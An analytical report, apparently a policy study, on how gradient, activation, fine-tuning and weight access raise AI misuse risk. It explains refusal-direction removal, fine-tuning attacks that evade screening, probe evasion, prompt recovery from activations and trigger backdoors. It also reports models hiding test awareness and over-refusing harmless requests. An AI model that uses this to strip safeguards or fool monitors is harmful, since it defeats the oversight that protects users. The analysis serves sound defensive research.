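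On this evidence, open models are a poor substitute for gradients on a recent closed model. Access to the closed model's gradients would therefore help an attacker a good deal if their only other option was a string optimised on an open model. Few attackers are in that position, because anyone can use text attacks.

### How much gradients on a closed model would add

Access to gradients would add almost no misuse risk for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as Timm and colleagues tested them, because a person who can find a universal jailbreak for $58 or $278 has no reason to write software for a gradient search.

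Gradients can help attackers more against better protected models, but the main protection on those models is often a filter, and gradients taken from the model don't show how to get past it. Davies and colleagues got around the refusal training of Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 with a simple handwritten jailbreak, and spent the hundreds of thousands of queries on the filters. Gradients from the model would have replaced only the handwritten jailbreak, which was the easy part of the attack.

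That could change as developers join the two parts. Cunningham and colleagues' final system includes probes, small classifiers that read the model's activations while it writes. They take very little compute to run and catch some things that a separate filter misses. If a developer let outsiders calculate gradients through the probes as well, an attacker could search for one string that defeated both the refusals and the probes. Nasr and colleagues recall that researchers did the equivalent to image classifiers and their detectors years ago. A developer can prevent this by supplying gradients for the model alone.

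Gradients are probably most useful to people who can run machine-learning software but have no talent for writing jailbreaks. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than the seven hours its experts needed, and a gradient search depends less on ingenuity. Against a model with strong refusal training and no filter, a gradient search might save them days or weeks. But no developer sells gradients to the public, and the few outsiders who might get them are specialists. Anyone who can also fine-tune the model or edit its activations has more direct ways to remove refusals.

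The remaining worry is that a jailbreak string can leave the secure environment even if the gradients cannot. An evaluator who finds a universal string can write it on paper, and it may then work for anyone with chat access. For example, if a leaked string is used 200 times a day and the developer takes ten days to notice and block it, people who never had deeper access will have used it 2,000 times. Counting only the evaluator's own misuse would therefore greatly understate the marginal risk.

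Text jailbreaks leak in the same way, and people often post them on forums. An optimised string is easier to handle in some ways, because the developer can block its exact wording and it contains no general trick for others to adapt. If the search ran on the developer's computers, the developer also has a record of the string and can test it against the public product before anyone else does. The developer has no such record if an attacker developed the string on a downloaded model.

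## Reading and changing a model's internal activations

An attacker with only gradients still has to find a prompt that gets past the model's refusals, but one who can edit the activations can bypass them without changing the prompt. On many open models, one small edit is enough to do this, because refusal depends largely on a single pattern in the activations.

### Traits as directions

The activations for one token are a list of several thousand numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Many traits of the model's text, such as humor, truthfulness, sentiment and language, correspond to directions in this space. Moving the point along the humor direction makes the text more humorous.

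Suppose a model has only two activations per token. Averaged over many harmful requests, they come to (4, 5), and averaged over many harmless ones, (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. Dividing by that length gives a refusal direction r = (0.6, 0.8). To remove it from an activation x, a researcher measures how far x extends along r and subtracts that much:

x′ = x − (x · r) r

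A harmful request that produces activations (5, 5) has a component of 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7 along r. Subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r. In a real model, thousands of other directions remain, so the activations still represent the user's request and the model's knowledge of the subject.

Steering adds a direction instead of removing it. Adding (3, 4) to the average harmless request moves it from (1, 1) to (4, 5), where harmful requests usually lie.

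### One edit on 13 models

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) tested removing and adding the direction in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing it led the models to answer harmful requests they had previously refused, and adding it led them to refuse harmless ones. For example, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga, with the explanation that yoga could be dangerous.

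They also built the change into the weights by subtracting the direction from every set of weights that writes to the activations. This edit, later known as abliteration, has exactly the same effect as subtracting the direction while the model runs. For six of the models, the table shows the percentage of 159 harmful requests each complied with.

| Model | Unedited | Edited | Edited, no system prompt |
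|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

The system prompt is text that the operator puts ahead of the conversation, and Llama 2's contained explicit safety guidelines. Anyone who holds the weights can leave it out, so the last column is the relevant one for a downloaded model. A company that hosts the model can keep the system prompt in place, and for Llama 2 70B that would have made the same edit far less useful.

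The edit barely affected general ability. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8 per cent on MMLU, a broad exam, compared with 79.9 before, and 90.8 per cent on school mathematics problems, compared with 91.2. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 1 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. Arditi and colleagues suggest this is because TruthfulQA's questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to what models refuse. Some text jailbreaks, such as the two that disguised requests to Claude Opus 4, reduce a model's ability far more than this edit did.

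Editing a 70-billion-parameter model to remove its refusals cost less than $5 in computing. But Arditi and colleagues judged that their method did not substantially change the risk of publishing weights, because people could already remove refusals by fine-tuning. They also warned that their findings might not hold for closed or later models.

### What later work has revised

Refusal involves more than one direction in a model's activations. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) used gradients to search for these directions instead of comparing average activations. It found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal, as well as separate directions that work independently. A defence that protects one direction may therefore leave others open. The directions found with gradients also did about 40 per cent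 less damage to TruthfulQA scores than those found by comparing averages, so gradient access can reduce the side effects of an activation edit.

The extra directions may matter less in practice than they seem to. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to requests too vague to answer. The directions clearly differed, but adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in nearly the same way. Removing the safety direction almost eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the models still refused 30 to 50 per cent of incomplete, ambiguous or impossible requests. Those refusals would hardly hinder someone seeking dangerous help.

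Newer models are not consistently better than older ones at resisting edits that remove refusals. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models, using the same search budget for both models in each pair. After refusal directions were removed, the newer model's refusal rate on harmful prompts ranged from 1 percentage point lower to 37 points higher than the older model's. With a method that fits a broader change to the weights, the range was 26 points lower to 34 points higher. Only the OLMo family's increase under direction removal clearly exceeded the variation between runs. An attacker with a larger search budget might remove more of the refusals.

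Developers can train models to resist the edit. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) trained models to give longer refusals that explain why they are refusing. These models still refused more than 90 per cent of harmful requests after the edit, whereas refusal rates in ordinary models fell by 70 to 80 percentage points. The edit also made the defended models less coherent, and so less useful to an attacker.

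Such results often look weaker against a wider set of attacks. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study from JP Morgan's AI research group, tested six published defences and its own on eight models. On Qwen2.5-7B, under an attack that automatically searches for the best edit, the undefended model had a harm score of 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three of the published defences did no better. One reduced the score to 0.05, but only about half of the defended model's replies were well-formed text.

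INSEP, the defence Brugere and colleagues propose, scored 0.17 without damaging the replies. It trains the model so that harmful and harmless requests overlap along the refusal direction. In the two-number example, the two averages would move so close together that their difference would reveal little. Brugere and colleagues acknowledge that the attackers' prompts largely overlapped with those used to train the defence. They did not test an attacker who searches for a new direction on the defended model, or one who fine-tunes it. INSEP probably makes the edit harder, but a determined attacker with the weights can keep trying.

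Stopping a model from refusing does not make it much more skilled. In an experiment Young cites, removing one direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50.

### What reading gives away

Reading a model's activations doesn't change its answers, but it can expose the prompt. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different prompts almost surely produce different activations in models of the usual design. They also recovered exact prompts one token at a time. For example, if the prompt is "The capital of Australia" and someone has recovered "The capital of", they can run the model with each possible next token until the activations match, which happens only for "Australia". This method requires the activations for every token at one layer and the ability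 to run the model.

In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) recovered most of a 4,112-token medical conversation from activations in the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, with a token-matching score of 86.9 out of 100. Without access to the weights, they trained a second model to translate activations back into text and scored 81.6 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens. One of their scenarios is a safety auditor who quietly stores activations and decodes them later. They tried four defences, including rounding the numbers and adding noise. None stopped the second attack without badly degrading the model.

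The risk of prompts being reconstructed from activations depends on who wrote the prompts. Evaluators gain nothing by reconstructing their own test prompts, but activations from customer traffic could let them read private conversations. A developer can avoid most of this risk by giving evaluators activations only for the evaluators' own prompts. Hidden system prompts are harder to protect because they come before the evaluator's text, and each token's activations depend on the tokens before it. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the last token's activations identify the whole prompt in principle, but left an efficient method of recovering the prompt from those activations to future work.

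Activations can also expose weights. Logits alone reveal a model's final layer only up to multiplication by an unknown matrix, but a user who also sees the hidden vectors entering that layer can calculate its weights exactly. In the earlier toy model, the hidden vector (1, 1) gave "Canberra" a logit of 3, and (1, −1) gave it a logit of 1. If the two weights are a and b, then a + b = 3 and a − b = 1, so a = 2 and b = 1. A developer can prevent this by withholding either the logits or the activations that enter the final layer.

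Reading activations can also help with other attacks. Arditi and colleagues examined one gibberish jailbreak string on a small Qwen model and found that it strongly suppressed the refusal direction. An attacker who could watch that direction would therefore know when a failed prompt had come close to working, which log-probabilities can also show. Like gradients, this access would help little against a separate filter.

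### Steering on the developer's computers

The edit works equally well on activations or weights, so the main difference is who controls it afterwards. On a hosted model, the developer receives each requested change, can log or reject it, and can start the next conversation with the original model. Input and output filters keep running. If someone builds the same change into downloaded weights, it lasts, and they can share the edited model. Young notes that many edited models are available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, so a person with no technical skill can download one.

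Hosted steering can weaken refusals even when the customer doesn't intend it to. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model complied with 4 per cent of harmful requests before steering. Steering it towards "self-awareness" raised this to 42 per cent, and adding simple jailbreaks raised it to 80 per cent. Across six models, steering raised the success rate of simple jailbreaks by up to 57 percentage points in some cases and lowered it by up to 50 in others, depending partly on how closely the steering direction aligned with the refusal direction. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that steering can weaken refusals by making their opening words less likely and by moving the model's internal representations of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones.

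A developer who sells a setting for tone or personality would need to check for this. Measuring the setting's overlap with the refusal direction may not be enough. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that, in earlier work, removing that overlap did not fully restore safety. The paper describes a way to learn which part of each steering vector reduces safety, and removing that part preserved both the model's safety and the intended effect.

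Customers who can write any activations might also evade safeguards that monitor activations, such as the probes in Anthropic's newest filters. These customers might change the numbers the probe checks as well as the answer. Brugere and colleagues cite research that reshaped activations to evade such classifiers without changing the model's behaviour. Filters that check the finished text don't have this weakness, so a developer should keep them on during steered sessions.

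### What activation access adds to other access

Write access to activations lets someone who could previously only query the model make one edit that works across many requests, instead of searching for a jailbreak. On a weakly protected model this saves little effort, because text jailbreaks are already easy to find. On a well-protected model the edit removes the refusals but not the filters, which are harder to get past. The added risk is therefore large only if the developer switches the filters off or they cover the subject poorly. Someone who can read activations but not change them gains much less.

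Write access to activations adds little misuse risk for someone who can already fine-tune the model, because fine-tuning can also remove refusals. It adds more when a hosted service screens training examples, because editing activations requires no harmful examples that the developer could catch. Read access still adds some risk in either case, since it may expose prompts or weights that fine-tuning does not.

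Hurel and colleagues treat altering activations and fine-tuning as one type of access. This grouping fits the two methods' similar effect on refusals, but on a hosted model only the fine-tuned copy lasts beyond the session.

### Detecting deception and test awareness

The main argument for granting activation access is that some models recognise tests, often without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, published by the American AI policy institute IAPS, reports that AISI found Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. The previous model identified them 72 per cent of the time and disclosed this in 11 per cent of interactions. Asking a model whether it is being tested doesn't solve the problem because the question itself suggests a test, as *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out.

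Reading a model's activations can reveal signs that it knows it is being tested, even when it doesn't say so. Apollo Research reports that Anthropic translated activations into text and found such signs 16 per cent of the time when the model never mentioned being tested. When Anthropic suppressed the related activations in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common, so a tester who relied on the unmodified models would have underestimated that misbehaviour.

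In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, researchers trained a model to write code differently during tests, so they knew how it behaved in deployment. Steering it during tests also restored that behavior. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that changing test awareness affected compliance with harmful requests differently in different models, so evaluators can't assume that test awareness always makes a model look safer.

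Probes can also learn the wrong thing. In the forum post *eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage*, a direction meant to separate test prompts from real ones correctly ranked a random pair, one of each, about 99 per cent of the time on familiar kinds of prompt. On new kinds it did so 81 per cent of the time, compared with about 64 per cent for controls such as prompt length and random directions. This signal is too weak to certify that a model believes it is in use.

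Supporters of deeper access reply that developers can contain its risks by keeping the model on their own computers. Casper and colleagues also propose secure research sites and legal obligations like those in other industries that use auditors. Apollo Research suggests isolated environments and asks that outside evaluators get the same steering tools as a company's own testers.

This reply is mostly convincing for activations. Unlike a leaked jailbreak string, a leaked steering vector is useless without write access to that model or its weights, and anyone who stole the weights could find a refusal direction themselves for a few dollars. The developer can also keep the raw activations on site and release only the results of an analysis, so that an auditor can't take the activations away and decode them.

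If a company turns off its filters and a tester steers the model into explaining how to make a weapon, containment can't stop the tester from remembering the explanation. Giving this access to a few vetted evaluators working on their own prompts is still worthwhile, because they add little risk and can find behaviour that querying misses. Letting every customer steer the model without restrictions would give the same ability to people with no reason to report what they find.

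## Fine-tuning access and the loss of safeguards

Fine-tuning a hosted model, unlike steering it, leaves behind an altered copy and doesn't require the customer to understand the model's internals. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly found that fine-tuning on as few as ten examples can remove most of a model's refusals, usually without making it noticeably worse at anything else.

### Why so little training is enough

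Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer. Given 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 per cent of the time. Those opening words account for most of the model's safety, because text that begins with a refusal rarely goes on to give harmful instructions. The researchers also tested versions of Llama 2 and Google's Gemma without refusal training. When they made each answer begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent for Llama 2 and from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent for Gemma.

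When researchers supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer, refusal-trained models that had almost never produced harmful answers did so more than half the time. This happens because refusal training gives models almost no practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer. People who write training examples don't write answers that start explaining how to build a bomb and then stop. Reinforcement learning scores only the answers a model produces itself, so it provides little of this practice once nearly all of those answers open with a refusal.

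Some arithmetic shows why fine-tuning undoes safeguards so fast. Training on an example raises each token's logit in proportion to one minus the probability the model already gave that token, the same rule that applied to the distilled student earlier. Suppose a customer trains the model on a harmful request with a full answer, and the model initially gives the answer's tokens these invented probabilities.

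| Position in the harmful answer | Probability before training | Push from training |
|---|---|---|
| 1st token | 0.01 | +0.99 |
| 5th token | 0.40 | +0.60 |
| 50th token | 0.90 | +0.10 |

Fine-tuning on harmful examples most strongly changes the model's predictions for the first few tokens of an answer, where refusal training made its changes. It has a weak effect on later tokens because the model could already write them, so it does little damage to other abilities. Qi, Panda and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. The rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 per cent to 22.4 per cent after two weight updates, 76.4 per cent after four and 87.9 per cent after six.

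This result and the single refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found both suggest that refusal depends on a small part of what a model computes. Developers can train refusal to extend deeper into an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained a model on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, which made it more robust to several prompt attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a newer training method that suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard one between the 20th and 100th tokens, and better resisted attacks that supply the start of the answer.

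Those gains are mainly against attacks that use prompts. To defend against fine-tuning attacks, Qi, Panda and colleagues proposed a training rule that limits how much fine-tuning can change the probabilities of a response's first tokens. A company can enforce that rule in its own fine-tuning service, but someone who has downloaded a model can ignore it.

### The 2023 experiments

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, an earlier study, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service and Llama-2-7b-Chat directly. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 requests covering 11 kinds of use that the two developers prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the percentage of answers graded most harmful.

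| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | After | Llama 2 7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8 | 88.8 | 0.3 | 50.0 |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8 | 91.8 | 0.3 | 80.0 |
| 10 examples with nothing explicitly harmful in them (highest result) | 0 | 87.3 | 0 | 72.1 |
| Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions | 5.5 | 31.8 | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Dolly, another such set | 4.5 | 23.9 | 0.6 | 12.1 |

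The starting rates differ because the tests used different system prompts. The job with 10 harmful examples cost less than $0.20, and as far as the researchers knew, none of their attacks triggered OpenAI's checks.

No attacker is involved in the last two rows. A school that tunes a model on its own lesson material could unintentionally end up with a chatbot that gives pupils harmful answers. Qi, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its refusals while learning something else, or that training it to be more helpful conflicts with refusing. Shallow refusal is a simple mechanism that could explain both. Answers in an ordinary dataset nearly always begin by complying, so training on them makes the model more likely to begin by complying with any request.

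The other early experiment used a downloaded model. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, spent less than $200 and used one graphics processor. LoRA, the light form of fine-tuning mentioned earlier, leaves the original weights W alone and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to them:

output = W·x + B·A·x

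For a layer with 4,096 × 4,096 weights, W has nearly 17 million numbers. If A and B are 8 entries wide, they have 65,536 numbers in total (2 × 4,096 × 8), about 0.4 per cent as many.

The original Llama 2-Chat 70B refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95 per cent), while the tuned version refused 5 (0.6 per cent). The original scored 0.62 on the MMLU exam and 0.82 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and the tuned version scored 0.63 and 0.83.

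The fall in refusals from 95 to 0.6 per cent overstates what fine-tuning added for an attacker, who could also have used a text jailbreak. On a second set of requests, a simple jailbreak cut the refusal rate of the original Llama 2-Chat models to between 35 and 55 per cent, and with the same jailbreak the tuned 7B and 70B models refused none of the requests. Against that baseline, fine-tuning lowered the refusal rate by 35 to 55 percentage points rather than about 95. Lermen and colleagues published neither the tuned weights nor their training data.

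### How newer models and services fare

By 2025, OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock screened their customers' training data, while Google's Vertex AI did not. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested all three services for FAR.AI, using a method that combined fine-tuning with jailbreak prompts and got past the screening. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku all came close to the maximum on a test that scores how specific and convincing a model's harmful answers are. A fine-tuning job cost $50 on average and took between 1.5 and 4 hours. Three of the four OpenAI models checked kept their MMLU scores, while GPT-4.1 mini's score fell. In several cases the newer models seemed more vulnerable than the older ones, which suggests that refusal training had not become much harder to undo.

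Safeguards on open models are no harder to remove. *GRP-Obliteration* (Salem, 2026) reports that training on a single prompt removed the refusals of fifteen models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, while largely preserving their usefulness. The models came from families including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) used Tinker, a hosted fine-tuning service, on gpt-oss-120b. Within ten training steps, the model complied with 98 to 100 per cent of harmful requests when the attacker had ten tries at each. Because anyone can download gpt-oss-120b, the service mainly saved the attacker from needing large computers.

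According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company will close its hosted fine-tuning service in January 2027, and since 2 July 2026 it has accepted new jobs only from organisations that had recently used a tuned model. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* documentation lists only three models, all versions of GPT-4.1 from April 2025. Customers can keep using existing tuned copies until OpenAI retires the underlying model, so a harmful copy that escaped detection can stay in use after the service closes.

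Other suppliers still offer fine-tuning. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists it for its own Nova models and for Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from 2024. Google Cloud offers it for Gemini, as described in *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*.

### The contest over hosted fine-tuning

A company that hosts fine-tuning can check the examples before training, test the fine-tuned model, and filter its inputs and outputs. Researchers have found ways past each of these safeguards.

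Screening training data catches crude attempts to remove safeguards if the screen is good enough. In 2023, OpenAI's general moderation tool flagged only 17 of the 100 harmful requests that Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained on, and 21 of the answers. GPT-4, used as a judge, flagged all 100 examples. But it flagged none of the ten examples in the third row of the table above, which weakened the model's safeguards nearly as much.

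A supplier can also mix refusals into the customer's training data. Adding 100 safety examples to the 100 harmful ones cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers after training from 91.8 to 23.0 per cent, still far above the 1.8 per cent it started with. Added refusals helped much less with harmless data. With 1,000 of them, the rate after training on the Alpaca data fell only from 31.8 to 22.1 per cent.

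OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, such as violence and advice on illicit acts, and blocks it if it fails too often in any of them. These tests can miss a model that behaves well until it receives a cue known only to the attacker. Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained a model that gave harmful answers to 4.2 per cent of test requests without the cue and 63.3 per cent of the same requests with it.

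In *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tuned GPT-4 to follow harmful instructions 99 per cent of the time while evading data inspection, safety tests and filters on its inputs and outputs. According to a survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), the attack also defeated a fourth defence, mixing in safety examples.

Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, a study led from AISI, that patching holes as researchers find them cannot fix monitors that judge each training example or exchange separately. They built attacks in which every training example and every later exchange was harmless by itself, which left such monitors nothing to detect. Their tuned OpenAI models answered multiple-choice questions about making improvised explosives. The attacks passed OpenAI's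 screening and a stricter monitor that the researchers designed, though that monitor did catch Halawi and colleagues' method.

The argument is sound for monitors of that kind, but the attack is slow. A choice among four options carries two bits of information. If a page of instructions holds 3,000 bits, an attacker would need at least 1,500 exchanges to extract it, and would have to know what to ask. A supplier could look for this pattern across a whole account, although Davies, Winsor and colleagues think such monitoring would be difficult because training sets are very large and attackers can hide their questions among unrelated requests.

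*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tests a detector that examines the whole fine-tuning job. An auditing agent, Claude Sonnet 4, reads the training data, questions the model before and after tuning, and gives a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers tested it on five harmless jobs and eight published attacks that ordinary content moderation misses. The agent caught 56.2 per cent of the attacks while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the harmless jobs. Running only a standard safety test on the tuned model caught 19.4 per cent at the same rate of false alarms.

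Suppose a supplier runs 10,000 jobs a month and 10 are malicious. At those rates the agent would flag five or six of the malicious jobs and about 100 harmless ones. Only one flag in 19 would be right, but staff could review about 105 jobs by hand. The bigger problem would be the four or five malicious jobs the agent misses.

Those rates are also uncertain. Egler and colleagues ran only 100 audits on harmless jobs, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent means one false alarm. With a threshold strict enough to avoid that one, the agent caught only 6.2 per cent of the attacks. Some of the harmless jobs had unintentionally weakened the model's refusals slightly, as Alpaca did, which makes it hard to draw a line between harmless jobs and attacks.

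### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also cause harm that neither the customer nor the supplier wanted. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code also misbehaved in conversations that had nothing to do with code. When they trained models on nearly identical code presented as material for a security course, the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The models must therefore have learned something from the apparent intent behind the code.

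The effect, called emergent misalignment, differs from the loss of refusals, which leads a model to help with harmful requests. A misaligned model may give harmful advice to a person who asked an innocent question. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), emergent misalignment appears across model families and sizes, even when the training changes very few weights.

One explanation is that a model has already learned to represent a malicious character from its original training text, and that bad examples strengthen this representation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested this with the technique used on refusals, by finding directions in the activations that correspond to the character. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero, while adding them to a model that had not been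 fine-tuned raised it to as much as 45.4 per cent. Fine-tuning on four unrelated kinds of bad data relied on the same directions, and spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects made the misalignment worse.

This is good causal evidence, because the researchers changed the suspected cause in both directions and the behaviour changed accordingly. Other work supports the same conclusion. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked the attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, in separately tuned models. Three of the five highest-ranked locations were the same in every model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict how well it would behave on particular questions afterwards. They also tried different training schedules, but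 did not find a strong version that learned the narrow task equally well without the wider damage.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work showing that measured rates shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that common measures can fail to distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. A figure such as 27.7 per cent is therefore useful for comparing models within one experiment, but not across experiments. The paper also says that the reason narrow data generalises so broadly is still disputed.

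Emergent misalignment adds little risk from criminals, who want an obedient model and not one that might mislead them too. It puts at risk the customers of a business that tunes a support assistant on careless data. Suppliers will miss it unless their tests cover subjects far from the training data. A supplier that hosts the fine-tuning controls the process, so it could also remove the malicious directions during training. Removing them later may not work, because edits to the finished weights left the misalignment in place.

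Someone could also deliberately plant the misbehaviour in a model that others will use. In one attack that Egler and colleagues tested, a copy of a model trained on insecure code behaved badly only when a trigger phrase appeared.

### The same attacker on a hosted service and at home

Someone with $200 and ordinary computer skills who wants a model that will help with a crime can use a company's fine-tuning service or train an open model themselves.

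| | Hosted service | Own or rented computer |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4.1 (existing customers only), Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini models | Any open-weight model the computer can run |
| Cost of tuning | About $50 a job | Under $2.50 for a 70-billion-parameter model |
| Obstacles | Screening, tests after training, filters | Learning the software, or finding a copy that someone else has tuned |
| Who can see it | The supplier sees the examples, the copy and every prompt | Nobody |
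| Who can stop it | The supplier can delete the copy | Nobody |

*Badllama 3* (2024) removed the refusals of Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes for $2.50. It produced a file of less than 100 megabytes that anyone can add to their own copy of the model. Some developers have tried to make open models that resist fine-tuning, but *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) got past two such defences without any fine-tuning.

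Hosted fine-tuning once gave users a clearly more capable model than they could download. Halawi and colleagues' method made GPT-4 somewhat worse, but it still beat large open models of the time on a test of school science questions. The models now offered for fine-tuning have probably lost that advantage. GPT-4.1 is 20 months old, and Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models, many of them open, trail American ones by seven months on average. Someone seeking to misuse a model can probably download a better one than GPT-4.1 for less money and use it without a supplier watching. The marginal risk of today's hosted fine-tuning is therefore small, but it would jump if a company offered the service on its best model.

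### Is fine-tuning the largest step short of the weights?

Four claims support ranking fine-tuning that high: it removes safeguards, the change lasts, a novice can do it, and it differs from handing over the weights only in that the supplier can see what is done.

Fine-tuning removed refusals on every model in the studies above. Filters stay in place on a hosted copy, but fine-tuning threatens them in a way that steering and gradient access do not, because a customer can train the copy to communicate in forms that the filters' designers did not foresee. It is unknown how well this works against the strongest filters. The attack on GPT-4 dates from 2024, before Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and nobody seems to have published a test of a maliciously tuned model behind filters of that quality.

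The change made by fine-tuning also lasts. This matters more when other people use the altered copy, as with the support assistant or a planted trigger, than when a misuser is the only user. Someone with write access to activations can get much the same effect on refusals by storing a steering vector and sending it with every prompt.

Novices can afford to remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning, but it is doubtful that they can get past strong screening. In 2023, when screening was weak, ten examples and 20 cents were enough. Getting past later defences took teams of researchers, and a novice who uploads openly harmful examples to a screened service will probably lose the account. A novice can succeed on an unscreened service, or with an open model and a file that someone else has fine-tuned.

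The supplier can see a hosted fine-tuning job but may not recognise that it is harmful, as the 56.2 per cent detection rate shows. If it keeps the training files, it can run a better detector over them later and delete the fine-tuned models it should have refused to make. Nobody can do this once the weights are on someone else's computer.

Murphy and colleagues advise treating the release of any fine-tunable model as the release of its "evil twin", which is equally capable and will comply with any request. This advice is right for open weights and for hosted services without screening or filters. It overstates the danger of a service that audits whole fine-tuning jobs and keeps strong filters on the tuned model, because an attacker who removes the refusals must still get past the audits and filters, which are harder to defeat.

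With that qualification, fine-tuning adds more misuse risk than any other kind of access that companies have sold openly. Write access to activations adds nearly as much, but it can't teach the model anything new.

Charnock and colleagues warn that outside evaluators who can fine-tune a model and also study its safety classifiers would learn how to get around both, and that this knowledge could help attackers if it leaked. They recommend separating duties, as other industries do, so a developer could give the two kinds of access to different teams.

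## Releasing the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to delete harmful copies and to filter or monitor how people use the model. Theft of the weights has the same effect. A developer that shares the weights with one partner under contract gives up less control.

### The argument that release is the decisive step

The case for treating release as the point where risk jumps most has four premises:

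1. Nobody can recall copies of the weights.
2. Whoever holds the weights gains every other affordance at once.
3. The developer's filters and account monitoring don't come with the files.
4. If someone later finds a flaw or a dangerous ability, the developer cannot patch the copies.

A company that regrets selling log-probabilities or fine-tuning can stop, as Google and OpenAI did. It can't undo a release of the weights, so a mistake is more serious there than at any other level of access. How well each premise holds depends on how the weights left the company.

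| | Public release | Theft | One vetted partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Impossible | Impossible, and the owner may not know | The developer can demand deletion but can't easily check it |
| Other affordances | All, for anyone with skill and computers | All | All, unless the files stay on locked hardware |
| Filters and monitoring | Gone, unless the user rents the model from a host that adds its own | Gone | The partner can run them under the contract |
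| Patches | Attackers can keep the old version | None | The partner can install them |

Published copies are nearly as hard to trace as to recall. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, says people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Some copies become less dangerous with age. A model that could break into the software of 2023 is less useful once the owners have fixed that software, but instructions for making a pathogen would work just as well in ten years.

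The premise about affordances is true by definition, and people without the skill to use those affordances can download a copy of the model that someone else has altered. The committee estimates that removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3, a leading open model from the Chinese company Z.AI, costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

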